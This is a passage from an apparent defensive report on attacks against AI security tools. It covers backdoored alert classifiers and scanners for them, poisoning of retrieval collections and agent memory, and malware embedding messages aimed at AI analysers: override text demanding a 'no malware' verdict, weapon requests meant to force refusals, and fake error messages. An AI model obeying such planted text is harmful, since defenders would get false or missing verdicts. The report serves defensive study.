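| Always answers "malicious" | – | about 15% | 0% |
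| Always answers "benign" | – | about 85% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models have a "perfect, reliable backdoor" and yet score 4.5 times as high as the untuned ones. But a program that always answers "benign" would do about as well on both tests. It would have no backdoor, because it would treat Alice like everyone else. A team that looked at anything besides accuracy would soon notice that the program was useless.

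The exact scores make this explanation more likely. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, despite their different designs and sizes, and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%, which adds up to 100%. All three would get these scores if they took the same test and the untuned model labeled every alert malicious while the poisoned ones labeled every alert benign. This fits with the untuned models labeling all of Alice's alerts malicious. A random test set of about 100 alerts could easily contain 17% malicious alerts instead of 15%.

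Llama's drop in accuracy also suggests that the poisoned model missed everybody's malicious alerts. If it had learned to ignore only Alice, its score on ordinary alerts should have stayed near the clean model's 96%. Instead it fell by 13 points, roughly what it would lose by missing all malicious alerts.

The clean Qwen model may have dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts because it missed most malicious alerts, whoever they came from. Karlsen and Eilertsen instead attribute the figure to an inherent difficulty with Alice's alerts. If the model dismissed 71% of all malicious alerts and raised no false alarms, it would score about 89%, not far from its actual 86%. The same calculation for the clean Llama model, which dismissed 20% of Alice's alerts, gives 97%, against an actual 96%. These scores are therefore no evidence that Alice's alerts were unusually hard.

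This does not prove that the poisoned models lacked a backdoor. A model could reach 82.7% by catching some malicious alerts and mislabelling some benign ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report the share of other users' malicious alerts that the poisoned models dismissed, a figure that would settle the question. They acknowledge that their data are synthetic and much simpler than real logs, and they call the work an early investigation.

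Their warning about benchmark scores still holds, perhaps more than they intended. About 90% of their imagined team's alerts need no further investigation, so a model that dismissed everything would score about 90% on those alerts and might look very successful in a busy week.

### Telling a backdoor from a general bias

A better test would take a set of malicious alerts and change only the name in each. The experimenter would run every version through the poisoned model and through a clean model that had the same training without the poisoned examples. Let *M* be the share of malicious alerts that a model dismisses. The size of the backdoor, *B*, is then:

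*B* = [*M*(poisoned, Alice) − *M*(poisoned, others)] − [*M*(clean, Alice) − *M*(clean, others)]

Suppose the clean model dismisses 20% of alerts regardless of the name. If the poisoned model dismisses 100% of Alice's alerts and 20% of everyone else's, *B* is 80 percentage points and the backdoor is real. If it dismisses 100% of everyone's, *B* is zero and the model is simply a poor classifier. Names that resemble Alice are also worth including. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoored models mostly ignored similar-looking triggers.

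Hughes and colleagues used controls of this kind on a related task. Some of their models labeled requests as safe or unsafe, with a backdoor that made them call harmful requests safe when a particular word was present. The most successful version of Llama 3.3 70B called 96% of harmful requests safe with the trigger and 8% without it. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 70% and 0%. Language-model classifiers can therefore have selective backdoors, and there is no obvious reason why a security alert classifier couldn't have one too.

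The same tests also show that a general bias can easily be mistaken for a backdoor. In the strongest Qwen3 4B result, the classifier called 100% of harmful requests safe with the trigger and 1% without it. But in the search for triggers on a Qwen3 4B classifier, adding 97% of randomly chosen tokens also flipped the label, so the effect was not specific to the trigger. Comparing only inputs with and without the trigger would have missed this.

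Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted, mislabelling at most 15% of harmful requests with the trigger. For most of these models, 10% of the training data was poisoned, close to the 9% in Karlsen and Eilertsen's dataset. After training on that dataset, the same base model dismissed all of Alice's alerts. Both results can be correct because the tasks and training methods differ, but the contrast is another reason to want the missing number.

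### Wrong labels in malware training sets

The strongest 2026 poisoning result on security models concerns malware detectors that are not language models. The clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues relied on correct labels and needed some knowledge of the classifier's features. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce wrong labels without knowing anything about the detector.

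Many of the antivirus engines that supply the training labels still look for short, specific patterns, while a learned detector uses broader features of the file. Yang and colleagues changed a tiny part of a malicious file so that the engines labeled it benign, though the features used by the detector stayed almost the same. A developer who trains on the altered file teaches the detector to classify similar files as benign. The attacker can then use the original malware unchanged.

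The tests used 13 antivirus engines, eight detectors and 60 target files, half of them malicious and half benign. The attack aimed to make the detectors pass the malicious targets and flag the benign ones. The detectors misjudged 92.08% of the targets on average with 100 poisoned files per target, and 56.25% with five. Accuracy on other files hardly changed. The average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the best of the six poisoning defences that Yang and colleagues tried.

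A hundred files are 0.06% of the training set, but attacking all 60 targets at once required poisoning 3.7% of it. An attacker protecting a single program could succeed with much less. In a separate test on WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, 100 poisoned files fooled all eight detectors.

The attack worked less well on the real labelling service. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered malicious files to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that detected them fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a developer to label the files benign. Making harmless files look malicious was easier, with average detections rising from 0 to 25.9. So far, the demonstrated risk is false alarms about legitimate software, while hidden malware remains a possibility. A language model fine-tuned on labels from the same services would be trained on the same errors, though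 it might respond differently.

### How a poisoned model could reach a security team

The simplest route is a downloaded model, as in the scenario Karlsen and Eilertsen imagined. Downloading models is routine. According to Fendley and colleagues, the four most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had been downloaded more than 250 million times.

An attacker may also poison the data that a vendor or team uses for fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often crowdsource this data or take it from open-source communities, and have trouble checking it. Souly and colleagues add that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write examples, but they say that how practical this is has been studied less than how practical it is to poison web pages.

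A team's own alert history is a third source. An intruder with an ordinary account could spend weeks causing strange but harmless alerts, which analysts would correctly mark as benign. If those alerts became training data, the model might learn to classify the account's activity as benign. But harmless alerts may not be enough to make it misclassify obviously malicious ones. Poisoned documents that a tool looks up at run time can cause similar errors without changing the model.

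A team can check a downloaded model's origin with a digital signature. The publisher signs the file, and the team verifies that nobody has changed it since. This protects against someone replacing the file on a download site, but it doesn't reveal what data the publisher trained the model on. Karlsen and Eilertsen could have signed their poisoned Llama model, and the signature would have been valid. Verifying a signature can't detect a backdoor because it doesn't involve testing the model's behaviour.

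Scanning a model's files for malware also misses backdoors in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors from malicious code hidden in the files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for that code, and Microsoft scans prominent models in its own catalogue for it. A backdoor in the weights is only some numbers among billions, so finding it takes different methods.

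### Searching a model for a backdoor

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs a model's files but no information about the trigger or what it does. It uses the fact that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It does this with 510 different settings and collects what the model writes, which often includes pieces of training data.
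2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It tries pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, while the model's internal links between the question and the trigger are weak.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

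An alert classifier would probably be harder for the scanner. A model that suddenly repeats a hostile sentence stands out, whereas a triage model normally answers "benign" most of the time. The scanner also tries its candidates on general questions, which might not reveal a backdoor that affects only malicious alerts. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a flipped verdict. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

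BAIT, an older scanner, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT supplies possible first tokens and checks whether the model always continues with the same text. If the attacker's output is a one-token verdict, there is no continuation to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured BAIT detection rates of 43% to 92% on three model families with fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT did not finish within a day on a fourth family.

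Triggers based on a topic are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether it would leak the trigger, which Microsoft's approach relies on. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner. Teams that can't inspect the weights can only study what a model writes. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model its own output, on the theory that a backdoored model will drift towards the malicious patterns in its training data.

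*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but failed on models that Khilar had trained to evade it. Those weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first. A capable attacker could presumably train a model to evade a scanner in the same way once the scanner is public.

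### Testing by user and host

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because language models have countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, telling a model to answer in Spanish changes its output as dramatically as any trigger. This is a problem for a general scanner, but a security team has an advantage over most defenders. It knows the behaviour it fears, a malicious alert labelled "benign", and it has lists of likely triggers, namely its own users, computers and network addresses.

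The team could start with malicious alerts that the model catches when they come from an invented user, then substitute each real user's name and look for verdicts that change. Using only alerts that the model already catches keeps a generally poor model from looking like a backdoored one. Testing 10,000 users with ten alerts each takes 100,000 short queries, which is feasible on a team's own hardware. The same method works for computer names and addresses.

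The closest measured equivalent is a search by Hughes and colleagues, who tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the backdoor barely worked or many other tokens worked just as well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and a security team can't be sure that its own list would include it.

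Testing with a list of users would miss a trigger that combines a name with a particular computer, or one that depends on the length of the alert, as in *MetaBackdoor*. It would also miss accounts created after the test, so an attacker who expects to be able to create one could train the model to ignore a user who doesn't exist yet.

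## Poisoned threat reports, knowledge bases and agent memory

If a model retrieves documents, an attacker can mislead it without a backdoor by planting a false document months before the break-in. The document might be among a team's records of past incidents, its guides for responding to attacks, or its threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods).

### How a security assistant looks things up

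*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) describes a typical collection, which combines vulnerability records, government advisories, vendors' malware analyses and reports on hacking campaigns. Software splits each document into passages and converts every passage into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole passage. When an alert arrives, the tool makes an embedding *q* of its question and compares it with each passage's embedding *t*, often by cosine similarity:

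sim(*q*, *t*) = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| |*t*|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. The tool then puts the top few passages in the model's input. One system in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) takes the best eight passages of 600 words each and places them unchanged before the prompt. Microsoft's Copilot searches incidents from the last 180 days and keeps the five best matches, according to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024).

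Similarity says nothing about truth. A false report about a piece of software can score just as high as a true one.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text has to do. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Let *D* be the collection, Γ the attacker's texts, *Q* the question and *R* the answer that the attacker wants. The tool retrieves a set of *k* passages, *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ). A planted text *P* must meet two conditions:

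- **Retrieval:** *P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ), so *P* is among the *k* passages that reach the model.
- **Generation:** LLM(*Q*, {*P*}) = *R*, so the model gives the attacker's answer when *P* is the only passage it has.

The researchers built each text from a part that matched the question and a part of about 30 words that supported the false answer. They tried this on 100 factual questions from each of three collections, with models that vendors have since replaced. In the main test, they added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 passages, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Planting only one of the two parts worked less well:

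| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching part only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The size of the collection offered little protection because only the top five passages reached the model, and the attacker had planted five. When the attack worked as intended, almost all the passages the model received were the attacker's, which helps explain why it repeated them.

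*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per question, fewer than earlier attacks used, and still reported better results. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the models tested, which included GPT-4o.

### Claims that newer models can't check

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested security agents on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all much stronger than PaLM 2. The agents looked for ways to exploit vulnerabilities rather than triaging alerts, but they used the same kind of public write-ups that defenders read. The researchers wrote false write-ups, each in 30 to 60 minutes. A typical one claimed that a program had a protection it lacked. An agent that believed this would give up on a real vulnerability, and a defender's tool might similarly conclude that a server needs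 no patch.

In a test on 11 real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component. The other eight were published after its training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them. It rejected the eighth claim, about the database Redis, using its existing knowledge of Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted that claim.

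Park and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can check. It can reject a claim that contradicts the code in front of it, and sometimes one that contradicts its training. It tends to accept claims that depend on how outside software behaves when it runs. This explanation is partly circular, since the researchers used the observed results to sort claims into these groups. The gap between famous and new vulnerabilities doesn't depend on the sorting, though, and it is a problem for security teams because they most need to look things up when a vulnerability is new.

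When the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero on five practice challenges. But the agent had source code to check in those challenges. For a new flaw in a closed-source product, the same instruction might only lead the agent to answer "unverified".

### Fabricated threat intelligence

Experts have trouble with this too. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of a real text and used it to generate the rest. One result described a Chinese state hacking group as Russian.

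Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then judged 56 texts each, half of them fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes they saw as true, or 79%, and 206 of the 280 real texts, or 74%. Overall they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. (The paper also gives a figure of 36.8%, which its own table contradicts.)

The 79% makes the fakes look more convincing than they were. The professionals called about three quarters of all the texts true, so they weren't especially convinced by the fakes but couldn't tell them apart from the real texts. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, and a quick search would have exposed the group's false nationality. An automated pipeline may not do that search. Ranade and colleagues ran a fake text through software that builds a database of attacks. A query about the SolarWinds hack, a major 2020 intrusion,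 then returned invented methods alongside real ones.

Open threat-sharing feeds could spread such errors quickly. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) explains that standard formats let organisations share and load intelligence automatically. An entry can contain detection rules that go straight into the recipient's intrusion detection system. Attackers could also flood a feed with fake entries to bury the real ones, according to the paper.

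An intruder would most want an entry that makes their own address look harmless. Ranade and colleagues suggested replacing addresses in fake reports to achieve this, but left it to future work. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris still found a notable gap in methods for detecting fabricated reports and proposed using language models to validate them.

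### One wrongly closed ticket

A team can also poison its own records by accident. If a tool uses closed tickets as examples for later decisions, a mistake in one ticket can cause more mistakes. As *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, a closed alert may get no further review, so the first mistake may go unnoticed.

Such mistakes are common even without an attacker's help. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model called flash-lite closed 19 of 46 real attack cases that contained no text meant to mislead it. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 such cases.

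Suppose a tool retrieves the five most similar closed tickets for each new alert. It closes the alert itself if at least four are marked benign, and otherwise sends it to an analyst. An intruder triggers a series of nearly identical alerts. The five closest tickets are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, benign and malicious, so the first alert goes to a busy analyst, who wrongly marks it benign. That ticket becomes the best match for the intruder's next alert and pushes the fifth ticket off the list. Four of the five tickets are now marked benign, so the tool closes the alert itself.

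| Intruder's alert | Wrongly closed tickets retrieved | Correct "benign" tickets | "Malicious" tickets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Analyst closes it by mistake |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Tool closes it |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Tool closes it |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Tool closes it |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Tool closes it |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Tool closes it |

One human error has hidden five further alerts. If the analyst had marked the first alert malicious, the second would also have gone to an analyst. By the sixth alert, all the retrieved evidence comes from the intruder's activity. Correcting the first ticket no longer helps, because the tool's later closures are enough to fill the list of retrieved evidence.

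One fix is to keep the tool's own closures out of the collection. In this example the tool would still close alerts 2 to 6, because the analyst's mistake is enough to reach four out of five, but correcting that one ticket would then solve the problem. A real model also considers the content of the alert, so it would probably behave less mechanically than this rule.

Microsoft is more careful with its Security Alert Triage Agent, which automatically resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms. According to Microsoft's documentation, an analyst's correction to a verdict becomes a "lesson" in the agent's memory only if the analyst explicitly chooses to save it as one. The software runs basic checks for relevance and for conflicts with earlier feedback, and the feature covers only email and collaboration alerts. Security administrators can also reject feedback, according to an earlier Microsoft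 page about the agent. These controls prevent the automatic loop in the table, but a lesson from a mistaken analyst, or from an intruder using an analyst's account, could still affect many later alerts.

More ambitious designs would feed analysts' decisions back into the detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that the field still lacks an auditable way to do this without "attacker-controlled blind spots".

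### Poisoned agent memory

A false note in an agent's memory can outlast the text that caused it, as it did in Greshake and colleagues' test with a mock assistant. In an example from *MemSentry* (2026), an outsider tells a security operations agent to remember that traffic from a certain address is part of an approved red-team operation, in which hired experts imitate attackers. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical help desk agent that reads a false log entry, makes a user an administrator, and records the new status in memory. In later sessions, the agent trusts that user's requests because of that record.

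In *AgentPoison*, an influential early experiment on such attacks, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted examples of bad behaviour in an agent's memory or knowledge base and searched for a trigger that would retrieve them. The search favoured triggers that moved the embeddings of questions containing them close together and far from those of ordinary questions. A question with the trigger would therefore retrieve mostly planted examples, while other questions would rarely retrieve any.

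The researchers tested agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records, and poisoned less than 0.1% of the entries. They report that the trigger retrieved the planted examples 82% of the time and that the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Their abstract, however, gives an average success rate above 80%. Performance without the trigger fell by less than 1%. An attacker can't easily make a doctor type a trigger, but could perhaps put one in a log field that a triage tool copies into its search.

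Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write some entries directly. *MemSecBench* (2026) distinguishes this from getting an agent to store the text during an ordinary task. Later attacks do not need direct access. In MINJA, as summarised in *The Envelope Layer* (2026), the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries, and the agent's records of them contain malicious reasoning. MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes, which agents tend to imitate.

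*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The researchers added one hostile text to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna and one of five memory systems. As in *PoisonedRAG*, the text had to be retrieved and had to affect the model for the attack to work, so the third column below is the product of the first two. The last column is for texts that the researchers optimised for each memory system.

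| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Retrievals that led to the attacker's action | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once | Runs affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 30% |

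With Graphiti, the optimised text led to the attacker's action in 4% of runs when the agent first read it, but affected later tasks in 30%. A team that tested only the agent's immediate response would miss most of the damage.

In a separate test with mixed tasks, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The hostile text then affected 0% to 5% of later tasks, which was lower than with an empty memory for every system. These figures may better reflect an agent that a security team has used for months. But an intruder may need only one success, and the text still had an effect at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.

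People already try to poison assistants' memory outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Its researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The purpose was advertising, but an attacker could try the same technique.

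### What it costs to check sources

Teams can rank sources by reputation, an idea dating back at least to *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018). Park and colleagues call restricting an agent to established, trusted sources often the strongest practical defence. This restriction has little downside for Log4Shell, because good information about it is widely available. But the only useful account of a newly published vulnerability may be a blog post by an unknown author, which a strict ranking would hide.

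Digital signatures on feed entries would stop an outsider from posting under a trusted organisation's name. But as with downloaded models, a valid signature doesn't show that the content is sound, and a tool that required signatures would lose useful reports from people who don't sign them.

Even a true statement from a correctly identified source can mislead. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which one agent publishes a post that truthfully states its user's preference, and another agent reads the post and stores the preference as its own user's. Similarly, another company might correctly note that an address belongs to its approved scanner. That note would become dangerous if a security team's tool stored it as a note about the team's own network.

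Requiring agreement between sources works better. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several documents substantially reduced acceptance of false claims when correct ones were available, but failed when they weren't. An attacker can also fake agreement. At the rate Park and colleagues worked, three false write-ups would take between 90 minutes and three hours. Requiring agreement also delays defenders, since the first report of a new attack has no second source to confirm it.

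Expiry dates lose little new intelligence, but they discard old reports that may matter again when a hacking group returns. A 180-day limit, like the one in Copilot's incident search, would also leave a false entry in use for up to six months. In the ticket example, expiry might never help, because each wrong closure creates another ticket with a new date.

A team could reduce these drawbacks by letting the tool use unconfirmed information to raise an alarm but not to dismiss one. A new blog post could then prompt the tool to examine a server more closely, while a claim that an address is harmless would need confirmation from the team's own records. *MemSentry* proposes a related approach for memory, in which fixed rules about authority apply before the agent stores a note, regardless of the note's risk score. Attackers could still flood the tool with false warnings, and enough of them might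 hide a real one.

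## Malware that addresses the model examining it, from June 2025

A planted document misleads a tool only if the tool later looks it up. Malware authors can reach the model more directly, because a malware analysis tool has to read what they wrote, including comments and unused text that have no effect when the program runs. Since 2025, some have put messages to the model in that text. Early on, they asked the model for a clean verdict, but the best-known messages from mid-2026 seem to have been meant mainly to prevent any verdict. The researchers who reported these cases have not named any security product that the messages misled.

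### Skynet and FRUITSHELL

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program checked for signs of an analyst's test machine, tried to read the victim's private login key, and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. The program also contained a message telling language models to forget their earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that they had detected no malware.

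Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Neither followed the message, and both continued the analysis. Two models are a small sample, and OpenAI has since replaced both. But the attempt was clumsy, and Check Point thought it was probably not close to working.

The author's motive is less clear. The message is plainly a request for a false verdict, but the program was half-finished and printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. It may have been an experiment or even a joke, and Check Point said it could only speculate.

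*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey by the security company Cisco Talos of samples from January 2025 onward, traces the technique back to an older script, FRUITSHELL. This short script gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI models that they need not analyse the file because it only calculates prime numbers, but the script contains no code that does so. A capable model can check this claim against the code, as Park and colleagues' agents did with some of the false write-ups.

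Over the next 15 months, at least four actors copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. This doesn't show that the comment worked, since copying it is easy and the actors may never have tested it. Some of the users may not have been criminals. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, but Fetterman notes that Google has reported it in real attacks.

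### Hades and the forbidden subjects

A year after Skynet, the technique appeared in a large criminal campaign. On June 8, 2026, in a wave researchers call Hades, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of six Python packages, mostly for biology and machine-learning research. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes a program inside them that stole passwords and cloud keys, then tried to spread to other computers and packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 malicious releases of 143 packages in the wider campaign, though not all of them carried a message to a model.

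The main malicious file was larger than five megabytes. Its first 99 lines were a comment posing as a classified briefing, which claimed to suspend all safety rules and asked for instructions on making biological and nuclear weapons. The malware was on line 101. The attackers probably wanted the model to refuse, since any answer would have gone to the defender.

The comment's position at the top of the file may have helped. Many tools would give a model only part of such a long file, and Socket points out that some scanners start at the beginning. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* argues that a tool that reads the whole file at once would refuse wherever the comment appeared, because its safety layer considers the entire input. In a tool that reads in order, a comment at the top can stop the analysis before the model receives any of the real code.

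Researchers disagree about what the comment asked for. StepSecurity (2026) examined the same release of one package and describes instructions for the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified and write a safe report. The comment was 99 lines long, so it could have included both kinds of request. If so, the attackers were preparing for both a model that follows planted instructions and one that refuses.

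StepSecurity warns that such text can lead a scanner to miss malware but gives no example of one that did. Socket thinks it may work on "weak pipelines" and calls it "not a magical bypass". Socket also published its AI scanner's correct analysis of one of the campaign's packages, but that package contained only the program that looks for the malicious file, not the file with the comment. The analysis is therefore no evidence that the scanner would have resisted the comment.

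Defenders quarantined each of the six packages between 3 and 23 minutes after publication, according to Raj's timings. One giveaway was the upload record, which showed that the attackers had used a JavaScript program to upload Python packages. Python developers would not normally do this, and no comment inside a file could change the record. Stolen data still began to arrive in the attackers' account within 20 minutes, so the fast detection limited the damage but did not prevent it.

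### Thirty-eight false messages in macOS.Gaslight

Later that month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described spyware for Macs that tried to trick the model examining it into treating its own tools as broken. The spyware collects browser data and saved passwords and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

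The program contains 38 invented system messages. Some report that a login token has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that an operation has failed repeatedly. Others warn of security flaws. The author surrounded them with markers like those a triage tool puts around a sample. A model that mistook the messages for reports from its tool might treat the analysis as failed and stop, or deliver only part of it.

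This design is more careful than Skynet's. The messages give the model a reason to stop rather than an order, which its developers have probably trained it to distrust in a sample. The markers also show that the author had thought about how triage tools build their prompts. They would presumably work best against a tool that uses similar markers.

The intention of the messages is clear, but SentinelLABS reported no test of them on any model. It found that none of VirusTotal's static engines, which judge a file without running it, detected the program a month after its upload. This result can't be credited to the 38 messages, because such engines search files for known patterns and features and don't interpret text such as a false report about disk space. Apple's built-in protection did detect the file, but only by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.

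### GuardBreaker

The simplest version came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that spies on Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script the group used in the early stages of an attack on a Ukrainian target. The script downloads a program that installs the group's other malware. One of the script's comments is a request for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and not read the rest of the script.

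In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether well-known analysis programs were running on the computer. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the group usually targets transport and energy companies, and researchers have seen it pass victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. This makes GuardBreaker harder to dismiss as an experiment than Skynet.

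BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports identify no model or product that the comment got past. The group itself may not know whether the comment worked, because an attacker rarely sees the output of a victim's scanner.

### Why attackers would want a refusal

An attacker needs to do less to cause a refusal than to get a clean verdict, which requires the planted text to override the tool maker's instructions and the model to ignore malicious code that it can read. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some add separate filters that block a whole conversation, so the attacker only has to trigger these safeguards. Better resistance to prompt injection may not help much, because a filter can react to a text's subject even if the model correctly treats the text as evidence.

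One informal test suggests that this can happen with recent models. *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026), a blog post that discussed such a prompt, set off the safeguards itself. In July 2026, its author asked two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, to process the post, and neither would, though it discussed the models' limitations and did not request a weapon. The test makes the attackers' idea look plausible, but it was only one person using a chatbot. A company that builds a malware scanner may have different filters, and its instructions give the model a legitimate reason to read hostile text.

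Attackers have other ways to stop an analysis. According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm in the same family as Hades, included a special string intended to stop Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. ESET describes a JavaScript package that repeated one short phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious part. The likely aim was to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

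A refusal's big disadvantage for the attacker is that it's conspicuous. Few ordinary scripts make a model decline to discuss nuclear weapons, while a false "harmless" looks like thousands of other verdicts. This may be why attackers have not stopped requesting clean verdicts. Cloudflare was still finding reassuring comments in malicious scripts in March 2026.

### When "no answer" means "no threat"

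A refusal helps an intruder only if the tool handles it badly. The model can return "malicious", "clean" or no verdict, but a simple tool may allow for only two outcomes. For example, a tool might search the model's reply for the word "malicious" and raise an alert only if it finds it. A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the tool lets the file through. The same happens if the model runs out of space or stops after a false error message. The tool's maker may never have chosen to treat a missing verdict as "clean".

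Let *c* be the share of malicious files that the model wrongly labels clean, and *r* the share for which it gives no verdict. A tool that treats a missing verdict as clean misses *c* + *r*, while one that sends files without a verdict to a person misses *c* plus any that the person wrongly clears.

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 malicious files. Without planted text, it wrongly clears 5% of them. With planted text, it refuses to examine 300 and wrongly clears 5% of the other 700.

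| Planted text in the files | What the tool does without a verdict | Files passed as clean | Files sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | 50 | 0 |
| Yes | Treats the file as clean | 335 | 0 |
| Yes | Sends it to a person | 35 | 300 |

With the first rule, the planted text lets almost seven times as many malicious files through. With the second, the tool passes fewer malicious files than it would without the text, because 300 of them now go to an analyst. If the analyst examines those files properly, the attacker has gained nothing or may even have helped the defender.

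That last condition may not hold in a busy team. An attacker could submit thousands of harmless files containing the same comment, so that analysts start to dismiss refusals without reading the files. ESET also raises the possibility that attackers could cause delays by pushing AI agents towards actions that need human review. Escalation is still the better rule, but the team has to plan for the extra work.

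### What Talos found in 84 samples

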